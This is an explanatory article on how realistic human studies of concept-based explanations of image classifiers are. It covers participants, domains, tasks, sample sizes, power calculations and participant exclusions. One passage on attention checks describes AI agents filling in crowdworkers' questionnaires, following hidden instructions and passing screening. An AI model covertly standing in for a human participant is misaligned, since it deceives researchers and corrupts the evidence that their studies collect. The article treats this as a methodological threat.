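# How realistic are human studies of concept explanations? Participants, domains and tasks

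## What are concept explanations, and what makes a study of them ecologically valid?

A concept explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's prediction in terms of features that people already have words for, such as "striped chest" for a bird or "bone spur" for a knee x-ray. Most image classifiers are neural networks that go straight from pixels to a label, and a birdwatcher or a radiologist can't interpret the numbers they compute along the way. Concept explanations are meant to show people the grounds for a prediction in terms they understand, so that they know better when to accept it and when to overrule it. Whether that happens depends on people as well as models, so researchers run studies with people. How useful those studies are to a hospital or a fraud office depends on how closely they resemble the work done there. This resemblance is usually called ecological validity.

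### One model, two sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small model that distinguishes Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow. A concept encoder, g, takes a photograph, x, and returns six values, one each for "warm-colored eyebrow", "warm-colored chest", "plain sides", "crested head", "white throat" and "striped chest". Three of these concepts point to one species and three to the other. A predictor, f, computes the species, y, from the six values alone, so y = f(g(x)). This kind of model is called a concept bottleneck model (CBM) because everything it extracts from the photograph must pass through the concepts before it can reach the label.

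The predictor here is a logistic regression. It multiplies each concept value by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and converts the score into a probability. In an invented example of a correction, a striped chest adds 2 to the score for Savannah sparrow, and the other five concepts and the constant add up to −1.2 for one photograph. If the encoder misses the stripes, the score stays at −1.2, which means a 23% probability of Savannah, and the model outputs Le Conte's. When a user sees the stripes and switches that concept on, the score rises to 0.8, the probability rises to 69%, and the output changes to Savannah.

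In a concept intervention like this one, the user's value replaces the encoder's, and only f runs again. If the other terms had added up to −3, the same correction would not have changed the label, and the user would have learned that this prediction did not depend on the stripes.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name. Similar models for faces and animals existed by 2009, but ordinary networks soon beat them on accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed that bottleneck models could nearly match ordinary networks. They tested them on knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also used 112 yes-or-no attributes from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as a standard network. On the birds, the best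 of them misidentified the species in 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

Both the annotations and the training of such models affect what a user is looking at. The bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. A concept value can therefore describe the species rather than the bird in the picture, which matters when a person has to check it against the picture. Developers can train g and f separately, as Bogani and colleagues did, or jointly, by minimising the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts. With a small λ (Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds), the encoder can shift a concept away from the annotators' meaning if that improves the label prediction.

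Koh and colleagues also reported that accuracy rises substantially when a user corrects the model's concept mistakes, but they simulated an ideal user by replacing wrong values with the true ones from the dataset. A real user has to notice the mistake, know the right value and take the trouble to enter it. Koh and colleagues were explicit that an intervention changes a value inside the model without changing anything in the world. For example, swelling might predict severe arthritis very well without causing it. Entering "no swelling" would then change the model's prediction, but reducing the patient's swelling would not improve the joint.

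Instead of building concepts into a model, researchers can look for them in a finished network, for instance by training a simple classifier to detect "striped chest" from the network's internal activity, or by finding single neurons that correlate with it. Such post-hoc explanations spare developers from redesigning the model, but they can fail if the network never learned the concept. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the bird attributes off a standard network in this way, the average error was 9.3%, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. Post-hoc concepts also give users no obvious way to change the network's label, since the network doesn't compute the label from the readout. The term *concept explanation* now covers both built-in and post-hoc concepts, as well as other approaches. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the idea from Koh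 and colleagues' models to post-hoc analysis and to systems in which a large language model helps to generate and refine the concepts.

### Where "ecological validity" comes from

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception who worked in Vienna and later at Berkeley, coined the term "ecological validity" for a property of cues. People can seldom observe what they want to know directly, so they infer it from cues that are only probably right. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) illustrates this with a bail hearing. The judge cannot observe whether the defendant will abscond, and goes by cues such as age, offence and ties to the community. The ecological validity of community ties is the correlation, over many defendants, between those ties and absconding. An experiment cannot be ecologically valid in this original sense,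 because the term applies only to cues. For example, the ecological validity of a striped chest is the strength of its correlation with being a Savannah sparrow.

Brunswik had a separate idea, representative design, for what most people now mean by "ecological validity". It holds that experimenters should sample situations from the setting of interest as carefully as they sample people. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) accused his colleagues of applying a double standard. His examples were studies of whether people can judge intelligence from appearance. One had 63 judges but only 12 people for them to judge, and another had 323 judges but films of only 15 students. He also cited a newspaper report of a crowd that failed to tell a railroad president from a criminal, where those two men were the only stimuli. He thought individuals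 are probably much more alike than situations are, so sampling situations well may matter more.

In his own study, 25 people judged photographs of 46 others, and he measured the halo effect, the tendency of one impression to influence another. The correlation was about 0.6 whether he treated the judges or the photographed people as the sample, but the standard error was 0.04 for the judges and 0.09 for the photographed people. He used slightly different averages for the two, so the comparison is rough. The result was about twice as uncertain for new faces as for new judges, yet researchers usually reported only the uncertainty for judges.

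Research on concept explanations still has this imbalance. Before the sparrow experiment, Bogani and colleagues ran the same design with emails that might be phishing attempts. They ended up with 363 participants and a pool of only 30 emails, which they had picked for variety and difficulty. Their statistical analysis treats both emails and participants as sources of variation, which Brunswik's contemporaries did not do, but it can't make up for kinds of email that were missing from the pool.

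Brunswik's model case of a fully representative study had one main participant, a student. A recorder followed her through her ordinary days, stopped her 174 times at intervals to ask the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. In a later example, Kenneth Hammond, who carried on Brunswik's programme, showed 21 highway engineers videotapes from a car on 40 different highways and compared their safety judgements with each road's accident record (*A Maverick Reclaimed*, Science News). A factorial experiment, by contrast, crosses every level of every variable. For six sparrow features, that means showing all 64 combinations equally often, including combinations that no real bird has.

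Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, reduced the principle to a rule that results generalise only to the circumstances or objects the researcher sampled. Brunswik, in a passage reproduced by the Brunswik Society (2022), describes a further benefit of sampling, which is that a cue's occasional bad failures appear in proportion to the many cases where it works. This matters for any study of people working with a fallible model, because the experimenter usually decides how often the model will be wrong. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2024), in *Representative design*, are among those who still defend the idea, which they see as a clear way to reach general results.

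### From cues to "real life"

Over the decades, psychologists conflated Brunswik's two ideas, and "ecologically valid" came to mean roughly "like real life". Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) criticize this usage in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*. They cite an 1899 dispute in which Wesley Mills objected that cats shut in Edward Thorndike's puzzle boxes could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had called the situations unnatural without saying what was unfit about them. Holleman and colleagues think Thorndike had a point, and that critics of laboratory work have repeated Mills's mistake ever since. An experiment can resemble only particular settings, such as kitchens, waiting rooms or garage sales, rather than the "real world" in general, and people may direct their attention differently in each. In their own field, research on how people look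 at one another, they would rather speak of "cake-baking attention" than of "real-world attention". They recommend that researchers first name the setting, then say how the experiment represents it.

They suspect that the term could then be dropped. According to the milder entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, meanings evolve, which is not a fault in itself, but problems start when researchers treat the word as a box to tick for their own studies or use it to attack other people's.

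The everyday sense of ecological validity works for concept explanations, as long as we specify the intended use. Ecological validity is then the degree to which a study's people, materials, task and setting resemble those of that use. The sparrow experiment's ecological validity therefore depends on the use, and is fairly high for a birdwatching app but low for a radiology department.

Ecological validity is easy to confuse with internal and external validity. Dhami and colleagues define internal validity as how soundly a study demonstrates that one thing caused another, for example that the concepts, and not the mere presence of advice, improved people's decisions. External validity is whether that causal relationship holds beyond the circumstances of the study. A reader who knows the target use can judge ecological validity from the methods section, but needs evidence from other circumstances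 to settle external validity. A study's resemblance to the target use is a reason to expect that its result will carry over, though the results of some artificial experiments also carry over well.

Realism does not guarantee internal validity either. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe a trial in which five anaesthetists used historical surgical data to identify the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous shortage of oxygen in the blood. The doctors and data were real, but the trial compared doctors working from their own knowledge with doctors who had both a prediction and its explanation. No group had the prediction alone, so the trial cannot show whether the explanation contributed anything.

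### Three levels of evaluation

In computer science, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, and the field still uses the paper's names for them.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a formal proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features it uses. Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections fit this level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate when human studies have already validated the type of model, and acceptable when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

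Human-grounded evaluation asks people, usually lay people, to do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation (which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to be different. These are proxy tasks, since a clinician's job, for example, is not to predict a model's output. They are cheap to run, can draw on a large pool of participants, and suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure.

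Doshi-Velez and Kim define application-grounded evaluation as domain experts doing the work the system is meant for, such as "doctors performing diagnoses". They add a demanding standard, that the explanation should be compared with the help a human colleague would have offered.

The scheme is useful but incomplete. Human-grounded tasks are supposed to keep the essence of the real application, but Doshi-Velez and Kim list what that essence consists of as an open problem. The levels also tie the choice of people to the choice of task, so lay people doing a task of their own, such as sorting their email, fit awkwardly. The top level, application-grounded evaluation, is broad because it includes experts doing a "simpler or partial task", so two studies at that level can differ greatly in how well their results apply to a hospital.

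### People, domain, task, session

A study of concept explanations can depart from its target in four ways that matter, and considering them one at a time is more informative.

*People* covers who takes part and what they know. Studies commonly recruit crowdworkers, who do short paid jobs through platforms such as Prolific, which Bogani and colleagues used. Crowdworkers are a poor match for a dermatology clinic but a reasonable one for phishing, since ordinary email users have to spot it themselves.

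*Domain* covers the materials, such as birds or x-rays, and the concepts, which may be features that anyone can see or ones that take years of training to recognise. Bogani and colleagues chose two contrasting domains, emails and sparrows. Participants would know emails well but might disagree about whether one conveys "time pressure", while the sparrows were unfamiliar and their markings more a matter of fact.

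*Task* is what participants have to do and how the researcher scores it. Naming the species with the model's help is a decision task, while predicting the model's output or rating how satisfying an explanation feels is a proxy task. The task also includes the options participants have, because someone at work can often ask a colleague or put the case aside, which a participant can't do if the study only lets them press one of two buttons.

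*Session* covers how long the task lasts, how much practice participants get, whether they learn how they did, and the consequences of a mistake. In the sparrow experiment, participants had two practice trials and then ten birds, with a £5 bonus for the five most accurate people in each condition. The session was short and online, but Bogani and colleagues defend its lack of feedback as realistic, since in many settings nobody can check an answer on the spot.

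Other lists overlap with this one. The psychologist Mark Schmuckler, whose scheme Holleman and colleagues discuss, separates stimuli, task and research context, but leaves out the people. Amarasinghe and colleagues require the real task, real data, real users and a sound strategy for inference. The last requirement concerns internal validity. Their list leaves out the session, so a study can meet all four requirements in fifteen minutes with nothing at stake.

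*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that is much more realistic on some of the four than on others. Its twelve participants were doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. They worked with clinical photographs and with concepts that dermatologists use, such as "plaque" and "scale". Furby, Cunnington and colleagues class the study as application-grounded, and its participants and domain are close to those of a clinic. The task was diagnosis, but every image showed either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can look like it. Participants saw ten dataset images on a screen, with a slider for each concept, and had no patient to examine or question. The model was right on seven of the ten images, compared with about 88% in general testing,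 so the doctors saw it make mistakes at more than twice its usual rate.

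## Who takes part in these studies, and are there enough of them?

Doctors rarely take part in research on concept explanations, though Furby and colleagues' dermatology study had twelve. Most participants are crowdworkers, and a study with several hundred of them may have only 20 or 30 in each condition. Few studies measure how well people perform when given the explanations. Bogani and colleagues name a dozen papers that showed users concept explanations, and single out only two for measuring performance.

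### One study from start to finish

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how many concepts a person can cope with. Published methods used anywhere from 112 concepts, the bird attributes in Koh and colleagues' models, to nearly 1,200. The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform like Prolific. Workers had to be in the United States and have completed more than 1,000 tasks, with an approval rate of at least 98%. They earned $12 an hour, and the human studies cost about $800 in total. The workers rated their experience of machine learning at 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 5, between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

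The workers looked at photographs of places such as homes, hotels and shops. Each photograph came with a list of concepts, mostly objects, and the worker marked each concept as present or absent. The screen also showed four possible scene classes. Each class had a weighted sum of concepts, like the one in the sparrow model, and its total changed as the worker marked the list. The worker then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. This task is forward simulation, one of the proxy tasks on Doshi-Velez and Kim's list.

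Three groups worked with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively. A fourth saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each class. Each group had 25 workers, except the 32-concept group, which had 50. Workers in that group judged only five photographs, because judging ten with 32 concepts each had proved too long and overwhelming. Every group therefore produced 250 judgements, despite the difference in size.

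More concepts made people slower and less thorough. With 8 concepts, workers spotted 71.7% of those in the photograph and took a median of 17.4 seconds. With 32, they spotted 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds.

The number of concepts made almost no difference to how well the model's output could be predicted. Accuracy was 64.8% with 8 concepts, 63.2% with 16 and 63.6% with 32, compared with 60.0% for the group that saw examples. Guessing would give 25%. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that concept explanations offer "little to no advantage" over examples. However, the figures for the concept groups show how often the right class had the highest total after the worker marked the list, not how often the worker's own final answer was right. Ramaswamy and colleagues also used only photographs for which a perfect set of marks would lead to the model's prediction. This favoured the explanations, because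 no worker saw a case where the explanation itself was wrong.

In a second part of the study, workers chose between explanations that used few concepts and longer ones that accounted for more of the model's predictions. About 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Based on these results, Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended using at most about 32 concepts. Bogani and colleagues later cited the study as a reason to give their own models only six concepts.

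### What 25 people can detect

The "little to no advantage" conclusion depends on a difference of 4.8 percentage points between two groups of 25. To tell whether that difference is small or just uncertain, we need to know how much individual scores varied. The standard deviations were 23.9 points with 8 concepts and 30.2 with examples, or about 27 combined. If these figures describe the spread between workers, as their size suggests, we can use them to calculate how large a difference the study could detect.

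Take two groups of n people whose scores have the same standard deviation, σ. The difference between the group averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n), which is roughly how far it will typically be from the true difference. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would miss it through bad luck. For an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total. Dividing by σ gives the smallest difference that the experiment can reliably detect, in standard deviations:

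d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

With 25 people per group, the smallest effect a study can reliably detect is a d of about 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, that corresponds to a difference of about 22 percentage points. The observed difference was 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to +20, so the results are compatible with concepts being much worse or much better than examples. Detecting a true difference of 4.8 points would have taken about 500 people per group. There is better support for the finding that participants recognised a smaller share of the concepts when shown 32 rather than 8, a drop of 14.9 points, or about 2.3 standard errors on the same assumption.

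A null result from a small group is weak evidence that an explanation doesn't work, because it would be likely whether or not the explanation worked. Suppose that concepts improve accuracy by half a standard deviation. A study with 13 people per group would detect this only a quarter of the time, so it would give a null result 75% of the time, compared with 95% if there were no effect. With 85 people per group, a study would miss the effect only about 10% of the time, so a null result would be strong evidence against it.

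Small groups also distort the positive results. With 13 people per group, a difference is significant only if it is at least 0.77 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.5, every significant result in the same direction will exaggerate it by at least half.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) introduced CRAFT, a method that finds concepts in a trained network and can split them into narrower sub-concepts. To check that the sub-concepts made sense, they asked 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 lay people, all unpaid volunteers, to find the odd one out among five image fragments. With sub-concepts, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0% among lay people and from 70.2% to 74.8% among the machine-learning people. Only the lay people's improvement was significant, but the two improvements differ by just 1.3 percentage points, so the result gives no reason to think that sub-concepts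 help lay people more.

### How large the groups are elsewhere

CRAFT's main evaluation used Mechanical Turk workers who had completed 5,000 tasks and had an approval rate above 98%. They earned $1.40 for a session of 5 to 8 minutes. Each person studied five photographs with a classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new photographs without explanations. They repeated this twice with other photographs. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. In one of three scenarios, the classifier had learned a biased way of telling huskies from wolves.

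Fel and colleagues report 84 people for this scenario, but the groups they list (32, 22 and 22) add up to 76, so either a figure is wrong or the list leaves out eight people. The groups in the other two scenarios add up correctly. None of the listed groups worked without explanations, so the baseline scores seem to come from people in the earlier benchmark whose design the study followed. If so, people weren't randomly assigned to CRAFT or the baseline, and some of the difference in scores could come from differences between the two sets of workers.

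*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the same design to test a rival method. It recruited 531 people on Prolific, of whom 465 passed the screening, and paid them $2.00 for 8 to 10 minutes. These participants were split across three scenarios with five conditions each, so the average group had 31 people and the smallest had 18, though the paper describes the evaluation as large-scale. The earlier benchmark had 1,150 participants, which Fel and colleagues say made it the largest in explainable AI at the time. Its groups averaged about 48 people, across three scenarios with eight conditions each.

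The two studies that Bogani and colleagues singled out had even smaller groups. *State2Explanation*, by Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), had 15 people per condition. Furby and colleagues' study, in which lay people played Blackjack with a model's help, had 13.

| Study | Who took part, and for what pay | People per condition | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | US workers on Mechanical Turk, $12 an hour | 25 in three conditions, 50 in one | 0.79 for two groups of 25 |
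| Fel and colleagues, main evaluation | Mechanical Turk workers, $1.40 for 5–8 minutes | 22 to 32 | 0.84 to 0.70 |
| Geng and colleagues | Prolific workers, $2.00 for 8–10 minutes | 18 to 45 | 0.93 to 0.59 |
| *State2Explanation* | People playing game-like tasks | 15 | 1.02 |
| Furby and colleagues, lay study | Lay people playing Blackjack | 13 | 1.10 |
| Bogani and colleagues, emails and birds | UK workers on Prolific, £1.30 plus bonuses for the most accurate | 85 to 95 | 0.43 to 0.41 |

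The last column applies the formula to two groups of the size shown. The formula is slightly optimistic for the smallest groups because it leaves out the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation. It also assumes that scores are spread symmetrically, but Geng and colleagues found that many of their participants scored close to 100%. They therefore used rank-based tests, and noted that earlier studies of this kind had not reported checking the symmetry assumption.

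A small group is enough when an effect is large. In the husky and wolf task, the 30 participants given VisionLogic's explanations averaged 85%, and the 25 given no explanation averaged 68%. The difference, about 0.9 standard deviations, remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The same scenario also shows that sample size is only part of the problem. Both teams divided the average accuracy of people who had seen explanations by that of people who had seen none. For CRAFT on huskies and wolves, this ratio was 1.53 in its developers' study, with 32 participants, and 0.89 in Geng and colleagues' study, with 35. CRAFT's explanations therefore appeared to improve accuracy a great deal in the first study and to reduce it slightly in the second. Average accuracy with CRAFT was about 94% in the first study and 61% in the second, a gap too wide to be plausibly due to chance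 with groups of this size.

Geng and colleagues adapted the image sets, showed concepts as boxes drawn on the photographs, gave people more training examples than the earlier study had, and recruited from a different platform. Each team also compared its own method with a rival's. A larger sample in either study would have made its result more precise for that setup, but would not have shown which setup was closer to real use.

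### Choosing the number in advance

Before starting their study, Bogani and colleagues used simulation to calculate how many participants they needed. In this method, the researcher writes a statistical model of the whole experiment, including the effect to be detected and how much people and items vary. A computer generates many artificial datasets from that model and analyses each as if it were real. The power is the share of datasets in which the effect is significant. If the power is too low, the researcher adds simulated participants and runs the simulation again.

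Simulation can account for details that the simple formula leaves out, such as each person answering ten questions scored only as right or wrong. It also works for more complicated hypotheses. Bogani and colleagues wanted to detect a small three-way interaction, in which the effect of the model's help might depend on both an item's true class and whether the model had classified it correctly. They estimated by simulation that 340 people, or 85 per condition, would give 82% power. As with any power analysis, the accuracy of this estimate depends on the values assumed at the start.

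They recruited in batches until every condition had at least 85 eligible people. Between batches, they checked only who was eligible and did not look at the results. Testing the results after each batch and stopping once they were significant would have given them several chances of a false positive instead of one.

Even 85 people per condition can be too few to detect a small benefit. In the bird study, people who saw the concepts were 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the label, and the difference was not significant. If someone with a true accuracy of 80% classifies ten birds, their score will vary by about 13 points (one standard deviation) through luck alone. Multiplying this by 0.43 gives a smallest detectable difference of between 5 and 6 points, or nearly 7 after the correction for six comparisons. Differences in skill between people increase the smallest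 detectable difference further. The study could easily have missed a real benefit of 3 or 4 points, which might matter to an organisation making thousands of decisions.

Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, also planned their sample size. They compared lists of concepts written by people, by the language model GPT-4 and by an older reasoning program called ECII. Participants saw two sets of photographs, such as two kinds of scene, and chose which of two lists better described the difference between them. The researchers wanted at least 89 judgements of every question, so they recruited 300 workers on Mechanical Turk and paid each $5 for about 40 minutes. They excluded 35 for failing more than one attention check. The remaining 265 each answered a third of the questions, giving about 88 judgements per question, just under the target.

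Everyone in this study judged all three kinds of list, so general differences between workers largely cancelled out, making the design more efficient than one with separate groups. This design is harder to use when people make decisions with a model's help, because someone who has learned from the concepts on one set of birds can't forget them before doing the next set without help.

### Photographs are a sample too

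All these calculations are about the number of participants, but a study's result also depends on which photographs it includes. Brunswik's complaint that psychologists sampled people but forgot to sample situations therefore applies here too.

Suppose that 85 people each classify ten birds. Treating the 850 answers as independent would be a mistake, since some people are better at it than others and some birds are easier. A mixed-effects model makes room for both. In its basic form, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that person i classifies photograph j correctly are

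a + b × condition + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here, a is the general level and b is the effect of the condition, for example seeing concepts rather than only the label. uᵢ is how good person i is overall, and vⱼ is how easy photograph j is. The model treats the people and photographs as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. Because ten answers from one person share the same uᵢ, they count for less than ten answers from different people.

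Bogani and colleagues used a statistical model with these two terms, known as random intercepts. It allows for some photographs being harder than others for everyone, but assumes that the concepts have the same benefit for every photograph, on the log-odds scale. This is doubtful, since concepts may help when the AI model has detected a bird's stripes and do harm when it has missed them. Researchers can add a random slope, a term that lets the benefit vary between photographs, but they need a reasonable number of photographs to estimate it.

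Suppose, as an invented example, that the benefit of concepts varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a study uses four photographs, its estimate of the average benefit for photographs in general has a standard error of at least 10/√4 = 5 points, however many people take part. With 25 photographs, this minimum falls to 2 points.

The bird study had a pool of 20 photographs, and the model misidentified the bird in four of them. Each participant saw two of those four, so any conclusion about how people cope with the model's mistakes depends on four photographs, each seen by about 43 people per condition. In the email study, the model misclassified six emails. These cases matter most for judging whether an explanation helps people catch errors.

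Barua and colleagues emphasized their materials more, using 45 pairs of image sets with eight photographs in each set. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each kind of list a score θ such that list i beats list j with probability e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). They calculated the scores separately for each of the 45 pairs and then compared them. They fixed ECII's score at 0, while the lists written by people averaged 1.77 and GPT-4's averaged 0.72.

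Workers preferred GPT-4's list to ECII's in 63% of their choices, but GPT-4's scores varied widely across the 45 pairs, with a standard deviation (1.16) larger than their average. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, workers preferred ECII's list for about a quarter of the pairs. A study with only three or four pairs could have drawn mostly from that quarter and reached the opposite conclusion, however many workers it recruited.

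### Who is left after the exclusions

Online studies usually exclude people who don't appear to be paying attention. Barua and colleagues, for example, checked attention with questions where one of the lists consisted of random words. Their counts of people who failed none, one or several of these questions add up to 310 rather than 300. The number who failed none, 253, is probably a misprint for 243, which would also agree with the 265 people they analysed.

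Both Fel and colleagues and Geng and colleagues screened participants in three stages. People had to succeed in a practice session, pass a quiz on the instructions, and answer a check question in each test. In Geng and colleagues' study, the check used a photograph that people had seen in training and could still look up. This screening removes careless people, but the practice session also removes anyone who finds it hard to learn how a model behaves, which is close to the ability the studies measure. The results therefore apply to people who can learn the task quickly, and a product's users may include many who can't.

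About 12% of people failed the screening in the studies by Barua and colleagues and Geng and colleagues. Bogani and colleagues excluded 9% of people in their email study and 38% (209 of 551) in their bird study. Of those excluded from the bird study, 196 had failed at least one attention check. They were spread very unevenly between the conditions, with 130 in the group that had no support from the model, 38 in the group that saw only its label, 19 in the group that saw its concepts and 9 in the group that could change them.

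Judging by these numbers and the number of people who remained, about 60% of those with no support failed a check, compared with about 10% of those who could change concepts. Bogani and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar birds made people less engaged. They also suggest that people with no support missed the instructions hidden in the on-screen text as checks because they were not used to finding text there.

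Random assignment makes the conditions comparable at the start, but unequal exclusion can undo this. In an invented example, half the recruits in every condition are careful and half are careless. Without help, careful people get 78% of birds right and careless people 68%, and the model's help adds 8 points for both. If nobody is excluded, the averages are 73% without help and 81% with it, so the study finds the true benefit of 8 points. If the checks remove all the careless people from the group without help and none from the group with help, the averages are 78% and 81%, and the benefit appears to be only 3 points.

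If that is what happened in the bird study, the true benefit of the model's help was larger than the one reported. But if the people who overlooked the text were concentrating on the bird, the checks may have removed some of the best classifiers from the group without help, which would make the reported benefit too large. If missing the text had nothing to do with skill, the exclusions caused no bias. We can't tell which is true from the scores of the people who remained. Comparing everyone, including those who failed the checks, would show how much the result depends on the exclusions. Future studies could avoid the problem by checking attention before assigning people to conditions, when everyone has seen the same screens.

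The exclusions also affected how people were assigned to conditions. Bogani and colleagues assigned the first 400 people at random, then directed the other 151 to whichever conditions were still short of 85 eligible people. They report that the results were the same for the first 400 alone. This eases the concern about how the other 151 were assigned, but not the concern about unequal exclusions. Those exclusions could also bias the comparison between seeing only the label and seeing concepts, though the risk is smaller because the failure rates were closer, at about 31% and 18%.

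Language models have made it harder to tell what attention checks detect. They were designed to catch bored or hurried people, but a worker can now give a screenshot to a chatbot or let an AI agent fill in the whole questionnaire. Such a system is likely to follow a hidden written instruction and so pass the check. A model that can interpret photographs would probably pass a practice session and a quiz as well. Bogani and colleagues excluded anyone who left the browser tab more than three times, which would catch some people who copy questions into another window, but not someone using a phone.

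Undetected AI answers would do particular damage in this field. A vision model can go through a list of 32 household objects without getting tired, so a study like Ramaswamy and colleagues' might overestimate how well people cope with long explanations. Payment rules can add to the temptation to use AI. Geng and colleagues' instructions made payment depend on passing all the checks, and Bogani and colleagues offered a bonus for accuracy. Both are sensible ways to encourage effort, but they also reward participants who get better answers from AI.

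### Which people the platforms reach

Recruitment rules narrow the sample further. Ramaswamy et al. accepted only workers in the United States, and Bogani et al. accepted only native English speakers from the United Kingdom. Fel et al. and Geng et al. describe their participants by approval rate and don't name a country.

Whether this matters depends on the concepts. People in most countries could probably agree on whether a photograph contains a bed. Agreement on whether an email conveys "time pressure" or has an "operational tone", two concepts from Bogani and colleagues' email study, depends more on language and workplace habits. Restricting that study to native speakers reduced misunderstandings, but people who read English as a second language also receive phishing emails, and the study provides no evidence about whether the concepts would help them.

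Requiring a high approval rate also selects for experienced workers. Someone who has done 5,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk is used to reading instructions, following them exactly and moving on. Such workers may go through 32 concepts more patiently than a customer who just wants an answer, or more quickly and with less thought, because they can move on to another paid task.

### What crowdworkers are good for

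Crowdworkers make it possible to run studies large enough to be informative. Bogani and colleagues' two experiments produced 6,959 usable answers from 705 people. If all 952 recruits received the basic payment, the participants cost about £1,440 including bonuses, before platform fees. Researchers can also add participants in batches, as Bogani and colleagues did, which would be very difficult with a few dozen busy specialists.

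Replication is also easier. Geng and colleagues could test CRAFT again on new people because the design was public and participants were easy to find. Without that second study, the score of 1.53 would have gone unchallenged. Barua and colleagues reused 45 pairs of image sets from an earlier experiment, along with the lists that people and ECII had produced, and only had to add the lists from GPT-4. Ramaswamy and colleagues adapted an existing study interface and released their own version.

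For products aimed at the public, such as phishing warnings, crowdworkers are also the right people to ask. For other uses, the question is whether lay people can stand in for the intended users. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect their results on recognising concepts to hold however much people know about machine learning, because the task is only to say what is in a picture. They are less sure about the preference for short explanations, since a developer fixing a model might accept more concepts in exchange for a more accurate explanation. Their argument about recognition is reasonable for sofas and sinks, which everybody can recognise, but not for the bone spurs in Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays, because most crowdworkers couldn't tell whether the model had marked them correctly.

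## Do experts use explanations differently from lay people?

There are four reasons to expect experts and lay people to use concept explanations differently. The main one is that experts are better able to check an explanation against the input. Radiologists, for example, can check a reported bone spur against the x-ray, unlike most crowdworkers.

A dermatologist usually has a diagnosis in mind after looking at the picture and can compare the explanation with it, whereas a lay person may have little to go on besides the explanation. Experts may also object to the model's choice of concepts. The concepts in Furby and colleagues' dermatology model came from a list of 48 chosen by two dermatologists, but the researchers kept only the 22 that occurred at least 50 times in the data. A doctor who would recognise a growth by one of the rarer signs has no slider for that sign. Finally, experts have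 less to gain, because an explanation can't add more than 10 percentage points to the accuracy of someone who is already right 90% of the time.

A simple formula shows how these differences affect results. When there are only two possible answers, the user either accepts the model's answer or overrules it, and

team accuracy = m × A + (1 − m) × O

Here, m is the model's accuracy, A is the share of its correct answers that the user accepts, and O is the share of its wrong answers that the user overrules. Suppose m is 80%. An expert who accepts 95% of the correct answers and overrules half of the wrong ones gets 86% right. A lay person who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, and accepts 70% of both, gets 62% right but would get 80% by accepting everything. So deferring to a good model can be sensible for people who can't check it, although they will repeat all its mistakes. An explanation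 improves accuracy only if it raises A or O without lowering the other too much.

### Twelve doctors and a skin model

All the doctors in Furby and colleagues' dermatology study saw the model's label and its adjustable concepts. Six also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model. The doctors were right on 78.3% of the images, compared with 70% for the model. They were right on 88.3% of the melanomas and 68.3% of the harmless growths.

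Furby and colleagues don't report how often the doctors caught the model's mistakes, but we can work it out roughly from their totals. The twelve doctors gave 120 answers, 84 of them on images that the model had classified correctly and 36 on images it had got wrong. About 94 of the answers were right, and 93 agreed with the model's original label. With two possible answers, these totals imply that the doctors accepted about 90% of the model's correct labels and overruled about half of the wrong ones. (The published percentages don't fit together exactly, but the discrepancy is only about one answer.)

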